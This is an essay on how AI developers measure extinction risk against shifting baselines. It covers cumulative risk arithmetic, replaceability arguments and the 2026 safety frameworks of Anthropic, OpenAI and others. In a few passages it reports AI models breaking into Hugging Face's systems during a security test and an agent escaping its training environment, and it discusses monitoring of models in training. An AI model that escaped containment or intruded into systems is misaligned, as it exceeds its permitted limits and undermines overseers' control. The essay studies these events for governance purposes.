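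1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

| Number of releases | Risk added by the latest release | Total risk from all releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |

The third release takes the total past 1%, but the regulator never sees a reason to stop.

The 4.9% figure assumes that the risks from the ten models are independent. The total could be as low as 0.5% if all ten shared one hidden flaw that would either appear in the first release or never appear, and it could be well above 4.9% if the models made each other more dangerous. A regulator who looks only at single releases cannot tell these cases apart.

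The Frontier Model Forum calls this build-up "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. Alaga and Chen have the same worry about a move towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. None of them has measured such a rise in the risk of extinction. They argue that companies' methods could miss one, and the arithmetic supports this.

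### Taking one's own wrongdoing as given

A forecast of the current trajectory may include things the decision-maker ought not to do. Is a developer justified in treating its own future recklessness as a fixed part of the baseline, as if it had no control over it?

Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s, often through the case of Professor Procrastinate. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't write them.

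Actualists think the professor should decline, because what she would actually do after agreeing makes agreeing the worse choice. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Each view has an awkward result. A possibilist has to say that she ought to agree even though this will lead to the worst outcome, and would have to say the same if the student stood to suffer far more than a lost job. An actualist has to say that she escapes a duty because of her own bad habits.

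For an AI developer, actualism can be the stricter view. Suppose total extinction risk is 3% if a company builds a system and tests it thoroughly, 5% if it builds nothing, and 9% if it builds the system and launches early. An actualist who expects the company to give in to commercial pressure will tell it not to start. Real companies seldom know what they will do, and an honest one might estimate the chance *w* that it will launch early. The risk from starting is then

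3% × (1 − w) + 9% × w

which is below 5% only if *w* is less than one in three. A company that justifies a project by its intention to test thoroughly therefore needs some evidence that it will keep to that intention.

In another case from the encyclopedia, actualism permits much more. A mass murderer is able to refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill no one else. An actualist has to say that he should kill one person today. Similarly, a developer might argue for releasing a model with a 2% risk of extinction now because otherwise it would release one with a 10% risk next year. The objection to the angry man who choked the philosopher applies here too, because the developer could release neither model.

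In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), the philosophers Jackson and Pargetter defended a version of actualism that leaves room for this objection. In their view, what someone ought to do depends on the set of options considered. If the choice is between agreeing and declining, the professor ought to decline. If the choice covers the whole period, she ought to agree and write the comments. She cannot meet both obligations, but if she did agree and write the comments, agreeing would no longer lead to nothing, so she would have no duty to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting the right set of them. The developer's argument for its 2% release may evaluate the two options correctly, but it omits the option of releasing neither.

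Under securitism, a middle position, an agent may not treat her later bad conduct as given if she can form an intention today that would settle how she later acts. If nothing she intends today would make a difference, she should treat her future self much as she would treat another person. A developer that could give an outside body a binding veto over next year's launch therefore has no excuse for including a reckless launch in its baseline. Directors who expect their successors to be reckless and cannot bind them have a better excuse. Critics reply that securitism can still release people from duties because of their own bad character.

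Outsiders are in a different position, even according to possibilists. Someone advising the professor should probably tell her to decline, because the adviser cannot make her write. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Similarly, a regulator may plan for a company's likely misconduct when choosing a policy, but that does not entitle the company to use the same forecast in its own defence.

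### Fixed baselines and cumulative caps

One remedy for drift is to fix the baseline date. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a static historical standard. A company sets its threshold at a particular time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it when other companies release more dangerous models. In the ten-release example, the third release would fail because the total since the chosen date would exceed 1%.

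The Forum sees the advantage of consistency but objects that fixed standards "could handicap development" if other companies use weaker safeguards. A careful company might spend months on protections while a careless one took its customers. The Forum doubts that developers could keep to such standards without industry-wide or international rules. It represents the companies that would have to meet these standards, but the problem is real, because a fixed standard may not make anyone safer if the careful company loses its market position to the careless one. Several companies' policies already allow for competitors with weaker protections.

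This objection concerns what a company should be allowed to do, and does not make the fixed baseline a worse measure of risk. A company could report the increase since 2023 and then argue openly that its rivals' behaviour justified going ahead. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Disclosure would let outsiders notice the drift but would not stop it by itself.

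The Forum suggests that companies might commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That could slow a decline in standards. But it treats the industry's present level as acceptable, and if "current" means the industry's practice at the time of each release, standards can still fall.

A cap on cumulative risk is a more direct remedy. If the total risk from *n* equally risky and independent releases must not exceed a cap *C*, each release may add at most

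1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

The cap is an added-risk test applied to the whole series of releases. If the cap is 1% and there are ten releases, each could add about 0.1%, a fifth of what the developer in the example was adding. Alternatively, the first two could use up almost all of the 1%, and the rest would have to wait.

A related proposal, *CENTRY* (2026), uses a "risk budget" to limit how much risk each component of a single AI system may contribute, and updates the estimates as the system operates. A budget for a series of releases would need the same kind of accounting across models, including old ones still in use.

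Any cap depends on estimates of absolute risk, which may be wrong. If each release in the example added 1% rather than the 0.5% the developer had estimated, the total after ten releases would be 9.6%. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise regulators and developers to set thresholds with a margin of safety for such errors. They also recommend judging whether an increase is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case, which leaves open whether that base case should include other companies' models.

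The cap also has to apply to all companies together. If three companies each kept to their own cap of 1%, the combined risk could reach almost 3%, and a fourth company would be allowed another 1%. Sharing a single cap would require an authority that could refuse a release because other companies had already used up the allowed risk. Without one, a company that kept to its share couldn't be sure that its rivals would do the same.

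## Rivals' continued development as the baseline

A company that expects its rivals to keep building might defend its own work by arguing that advanced AI is coming anyway, so taking part changes little or even makes the outcome safer. The company is comparing its project with the rivals-continue baseline, the future expected if one developer stops and the others go on. People often call this defence the replaceability argument, because it depends on someone else being ready to do the same work.

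A developer's claim that it makes no difference to the risk from AI is separate from the claim that it reduces that risk. To support the first, it has to show that rivals would build an equally dangerous system at about the same time, and its own carefulness is irrelevant. To support the second, it has to show that it is more careful than its rivals, and that this care removes more danger than the developer adds by joining the race or making the others hurry. The first claim, if true, answers one objection to building AI, but it isn't a reason to build it, as the second would be.

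In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who could make the second claim. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with fewer scruples, who will push the research harder. Williams thought that counting consequences misses the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", which is close to the reasoning behind the added-risk test. In a companion case, which Woodard discusses, Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, so this responsibility can give way when the stakes are high enough.

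Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic makes things better, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that its founding idea was to leave the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He relies on a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt published safety techniques and copy practices that attract good staff, rather than on rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. On this account, Anthropic's benefit depends on changing what its rivals do, so it would be inconsistent to treat their conduct as fixed when assessing the harm.

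### Bandits and miners

Glover (1975) treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single act is too insignificant to matter. He observes that most people are reluctant to take it seriously, but anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

In his best-known example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's plate of beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

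Glover's answer is the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, lists this principle alongside his distinction between two kinds of threshold. Below a discrimination threshold, a harm is real but too small to notice, such as the loss of one bean. An absolute threshold separates two outcomes, as in an election, where a surplus vote changes nothing. The principle applies better to the bean case than to elections, and extinction is more like an election result, since nobody can cause a hundredth of an extinction. But a developer can still raise the probability of extinction by a small amount.

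Another reply is that someone can act unfairly by not doing their part, even if the result would be the same. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), Glover distinguished a person who stops helping to push a car, and so makes the others work harder, from a person who doesn't vote. Defenders of fairness answer that shirking is wrong even if it burdens nobody. This dispute doesn't matter in the case of a developer that keeps building while its rivals pause, because it would gain customers at their expense.

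Derek Parfit's argument partly supports the developer. In the chapter on moral mathematics in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each participant with an equal part of what a group achieves. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, illustrates the view with Parfit's rescue case. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to take the vacant place. An equal share of the miners comes to 25 lives, which seems to favour staying. But if the rescuer leaves, 110 people survive instead of 100, so being replaceable is sometimes an excellent reason to do something else.

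Parfit's idea of group harm comes from the same chapter, which treats ignoring it as a mistake. For example, two gunmen who fire fatal shots at the same moment kill their victim together, although neither makes a difference. Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Frank Jackson's view that consequentialists have no mistake to avoid here, and Ben Eggleston's objection that Parfit's position makes mere participation matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares.

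A developer's contribution may matter even without a theory of group harm. Kagan (2011) considers cases in which many people's acts together produce a bad result although no single act seems to affect it. He answers that one of the acts usually does affect it, but nobody knows in advance which one. If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, each shopper who buys one has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average.

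This reasoning makes it hard to call a contribution to AI risk negligible. With eight billion people alive, adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction means eight million expected deaths. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore tiny harms to large numbers of people, although she found his main arguments for this highly questionable. The argument about AI doesn't depend on imperceptible harms, since the harm each person risks is death.

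### The three-developer calculation

The AI researcher David Krueger objects that talk of marginal risk excuses reckless conduct. He asks readers to imagine a laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

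He is right about the laboratory, but it would also fail the marginal test. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a combined chance of 21%. The second therefore adds about 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone. Rivals' recklessness substantially reduces a developer's marginal risk only when their systems would cause the same catastrophe anyway.

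In the discussion that followed, one commenter said Krueger had missed the real defence, since people who build advanced AI believe they are improving the odds. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, not particular people's reasons for their work. He had also assumed that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be about a third to a tenth of the total.

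Another commenter produced a counter-example. Each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Each also has a 10% chance of having aligned its system by then. Whichever developer gets there first decides the outcome, because an aligned system would prevent later misaligned ones and a misaligned one would kill everyone. With *n* equally fast developers, the risk of extinction is

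0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that at least one reaches the dangerous level | Extinction risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Any of the three could truthfully say that if it dropped out, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points. Their marginal shares add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of the risk assigned to nobody. As in the earlier three-developer example, the first project adds most of the risk, and here the others largely duplicate it. Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his estimate works better when risks are small. With three independent risks of 1%, the marginal shares add up to 2.94 points of a 2.97-point total.

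Duplicate causes also complicate a legal test that Koessler and colleagues suggest for deciding which harms count towards a company's risk threshold. Under this "but-for" test, a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. With three developers this likely to succeed, the harm usually would have happened anyway. American courts face the same difficulty when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, but courts generally hold whoever started each fire liable.

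How much responsibility to assign each developer depends on what the figure is for. A company deciding whether to drop out alone should use the 2.88 points, and a government able to stop all three should use the full 89.28. An insurer dividing the liability needs shares that add up to the total. It could use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each developer would add over every order in which the three might arrive, and gives each of them 29.76 points. Parfit's rescue case shows why an equal share is a poor guide to whether to leave, but it doesn't count against using equal shares to divide liability.

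Even the smallest of these figures, 2.88 percentage points, means about 230 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A developer that called this "little difference" would be comparing its contribution with an appalling total of expected deaths.

### Shared flaws

The commenter treated the developers' chances of success as independent, but real developers use similar methods. If nobody knows whether those methods are safe, the developers may all be right or all be wrong. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of launching a system that kills everyone, and the others' systems offer no protection. The middle row of the table assumes a 50% chance that one shared flaw determines the outcome for all three.

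| Relation between failures | Risk with two developers | Risk with three | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| Even chance of a shared flaw | 14.5% | 18.6% | 4.1 points |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% | None |

A shared flaw lowers the total risk, as it did for a series of releases, and strengthens each developer's claim that its own project makes no difference. In the last row, this claim is true for all three developers, yet there is still a 10% chance that everyone dies. Stopping all three projects would remove that risk, but stopping only one would not reduce it. Because the flaw is shared, discovering that one system is unsafe would also be a reason to stop the other two.

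Krueger adds that more developers mean fiercer competition, which may encourage each to take more risks. The 10% would then rise with the number of developers, so the third developer could make a large difference even if every failure had the same cause.

### How rivals respond

All these calculations hold other developers' behaviour constant. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that including competitors' expected systems in the baseline could have a perverse result, in which each company "behaves recklessly in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly". Each company's forecast would then be accurate partly because companies had acted on such forecasts.

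Krueger points out that a very high risk changes the kind of problem the developers face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by building, whether or not the others build, so only enforcement will stop them. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, so they need assurance that the others will. A developer that built alone in the commenter's model would face a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, so it has a strong selfish reason to hold back if everyone else does. Once two rivals are building, joining them adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk and brings a chance of large profits. The same developer could reasonably want a pact but decide to race without one.

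How rivals respond matters just as much when a developer claims to make things better. Suppose that, in the same model with two rivals, a more careful newcomer has a 30% chance of having aligned its system, compared with the rivals' 10%. The table uses invented responses to show how much the newcomer's effect on risk depends on what the rivals do.

| Newcomer's choice and rivals' response | Each rival's chance of alignment | Newcomer's chance | Extinction risk |
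|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out, no response | 10% | – | 86.4% |
| Stays out, rivals take more care | 15% | – | 81.6% |
| Joins, no response | 10% | 30% | 82.7% |
| Joins, rivals copy its methods | 15% | 30% | 79.4% |
| Joins, rivals hurry | 5% | 30% | 86.0% |
| Joins, everyone hurries | 5% | 20% | 89.3% |

If rivals ignore the newcomer, its arrival reduces the risk by 3.7 points. It has to be much more careful than its rivals to reduce the risk at all, because a third project makes it more likely that somebody reaches the dangerous level. If its chance of alignment were below about 19%, nearly double its rivals' figure, its arrival would raise the total risk. If its arrival makes everyone hurry, including the newcomer itself, the risk is 2.9 points higher than if it had stayed out.

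Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can pull others towards good practices more strongly, being ahead also accelerates the field. In a reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to join two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead, which weakens the case for accepting the extra speed.

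### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI training unilaterally in August 2026. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test, and its upcoming model Astra seemed to be approaching a critical level of hacking ability. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful outputs, on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But it released Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing these measures.

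A second pause followed in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying that it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI would have lost little ground if every rival had paused too, so the phrase suggests that the others kept going. Still, anyone who assumed in July that OpenAI would continue at full speed would have been wrong twice within three months.

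By then, the companies' leaders were asking for restraint that would apply to everyone. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

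Amodei then published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. The plan's other steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, need coordination, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

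On 29 September six rival companies accepted the same terms in a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is evidence that a government can bring competitors to a common standard within weeks, but this standard covers how companies check their work and does not limit how fast they build.

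Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already accepted. Restraint may have spread from one company to another, but the companies may also have become more careful independently, in response to the same events. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was the Hugging Face incident, and he noted that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

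A clearer case of one company following another came in November. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He accepted that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's equivalent figures, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. However, a company gives up much less by disclosing figures than by pausing, and Kaplan's reply was partly a criticism.

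Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements, until they had better ways of monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan objected that each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. He also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, which makes their score per piece look better than OpenAI's.

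OpenAI made the proposal company policy on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a stag hunt, those details would let a developer trust its rivals enough to stop.

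Governments also use the replaceability argument. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Amodei also rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he thinks democratic countries can slow down while export controls hold China back. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could together spend up to eight months on safety without being overtaken, even if no Chinese developer slowed. China's conduct may not be fixed, and Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

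None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether rivals would stop in return for a binding promise. A developer could find out by publicly offering to halt at a stated level of capability if named competitors did the same under outside inspection. If the others refused, the developer would not have to halt, and it would have much better evidence for the rivals-continue baseline than its own expectation.

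## Which test company policies and laws apply

Several AI companies have written the rivals-continue baseline into their safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how they assess and limit severe risks. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had a framework. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All these provisions dated from October 2024 or later, apart from a narrow exception in Anthropic's first policy.

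### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not have them ready in time. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that the original aim was to reduce absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The 2023 policy thus applied the threshold form of the added-risk test, using a list of required safeguards instead of a numerical limit.

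Anthropic's 2023 policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency". If a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments. This exception follows the logic of the net-change test, because it lets the company add one risk in order to remove a larger one.

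Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act. It was now enough that Anthropic's AI made little difference, which is the weaker of the two replaceability claims, whereas the 2023 version had required the AI to help avert the catastrophe.

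Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards. For example, the announcement cites RAND's finding that protection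 against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the starting point for future safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but did not weaken those already in use. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and will adopt stricter safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

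This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. In that case, the strict safeguards applied under the old rule, but the looser ones apply under the new rule. Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

### What version 3.4 requires

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each type of catastrophe, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. If a model poses a significant absolute risk, Anthropic must say so even when the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems.

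If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic defends its decision partly by marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

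Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively low given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is the rivals-continue baseline, and "unavoidably" implies that the rivals' conduct is fixed. But the policy uses a 2023 baseline for help with designing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could therefore find a model dangerous by the 2023 standard and still release it because competitors' models are dangerous too.

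Another threshold, for AI that automates AI research, is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles relative to both the pace expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose progress on some index used to run at ten points a year and would have slowed to four without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ten. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without the tools, but this part of the threshold is not met because the pace is no faster than before. In the fuel-economy case, Judge Williams objected to using a comparison with the past in place of a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic defends its choice by saying that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady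 trend may simply continue.

The choice affects when two of Anthropic's three commitments about competitors apply, because those two cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
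| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | None specific to this case |

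The last case is not on the policy's list. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer.

Version 3.4 measures absolute risk but sets no limit on it. A report could put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still conclude that going ahead was justified. The risk-benefit determination is also not a net-change test for extinction, because the benefits do not have to be reductions in extinction risk and could include medical progress or economic growth.

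### The dispute over the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped develop the original idea of such policies in 2023. He argues that if one company paused while others continued, it would do little good, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period when a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and might make a later warning less believable.

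Karnofsky's other main argument is that a risk report should be easier to write truthfully if it triggers no automatic penalty. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he thought the company had not made unreasonable judgements.

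He does not rule out a unilateral pause, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions for one in advance, because they depend on the politics of the time and on what evidence would persuade people. He prefers goals that are difficult but achievable, and credits the old policy with getting many departments to work on stopping users from bypassing the safeguards against weapons development. By contrast, he thought that protecting models from state-backed thieves could have required pausing for years.

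Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 count somewhat against this, although most were short. His argument about evidence is stronger, but it also shows that the new policy can do little during the period he describes. If the public will not believe that the danger is high, a published report is unlikely to bring about the regulation that Anthropic says it needs.

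Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise but invoke the clause about competitors, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because relying on the clause would have given the company a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. That incentive remains because version 3.4 still allows a defence based on marginal risk, but the board and the trust must now approve it.

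They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, but a report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing similar reports. Williams and Freund add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have promised minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, regardless of what its rivals did.

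Zvi Mowshowitz is more hostile in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His main complaint is that the policy requires nothing before a release. Risk reports appear every three to six months, but new models come out about every two months. Anthropic does have to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but that analysis need not reach any particular conclusion. Mowshowitz also points out that the company decides whether its own argument for safety is "strong", and he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same.

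Mowshowitz identified the gap in the fourth row of the table and considers that situation the most likely. He expects Anthropic to proceed whenever it thinks itself sufficiently better than the competitor. If he is right, the commitments to delay will apply mainly when Anthropic has little to lose by delaying, either because no competitor is close behind or because everyone else is being careful too. He would require the board and the trust to approve every substantial increase in capability, whatever argument the company used.

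### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline even older than Anthropic's. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what those tools offer. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

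A separate clause covers a rival that releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

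The fourth condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective than the rival, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. If the rival's figure fell to 50%, OpenAI's minimum would fall with it. Most of the constraint therefore has to come from the second condition. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse, whereas Anthropic needs its board's approval beforehand if it relies heavily on marginal risk.

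Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, promised closer monitoring and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but did not mention the clause about rivals. Monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. A less careful rival could avoid using this extra computing power.

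Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices. The company wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, and ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument about risk backed by evidence. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A safety case can argue either that a risk is below a fixed limit or that it is no higher than a baseline, so the new approach could fit either test.

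Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the reasoning, describing some safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. The September version also allows weaker security for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing it openly outweigh the risks. The first condition uses a post-AI baseline, while the second weighs benefits directly.

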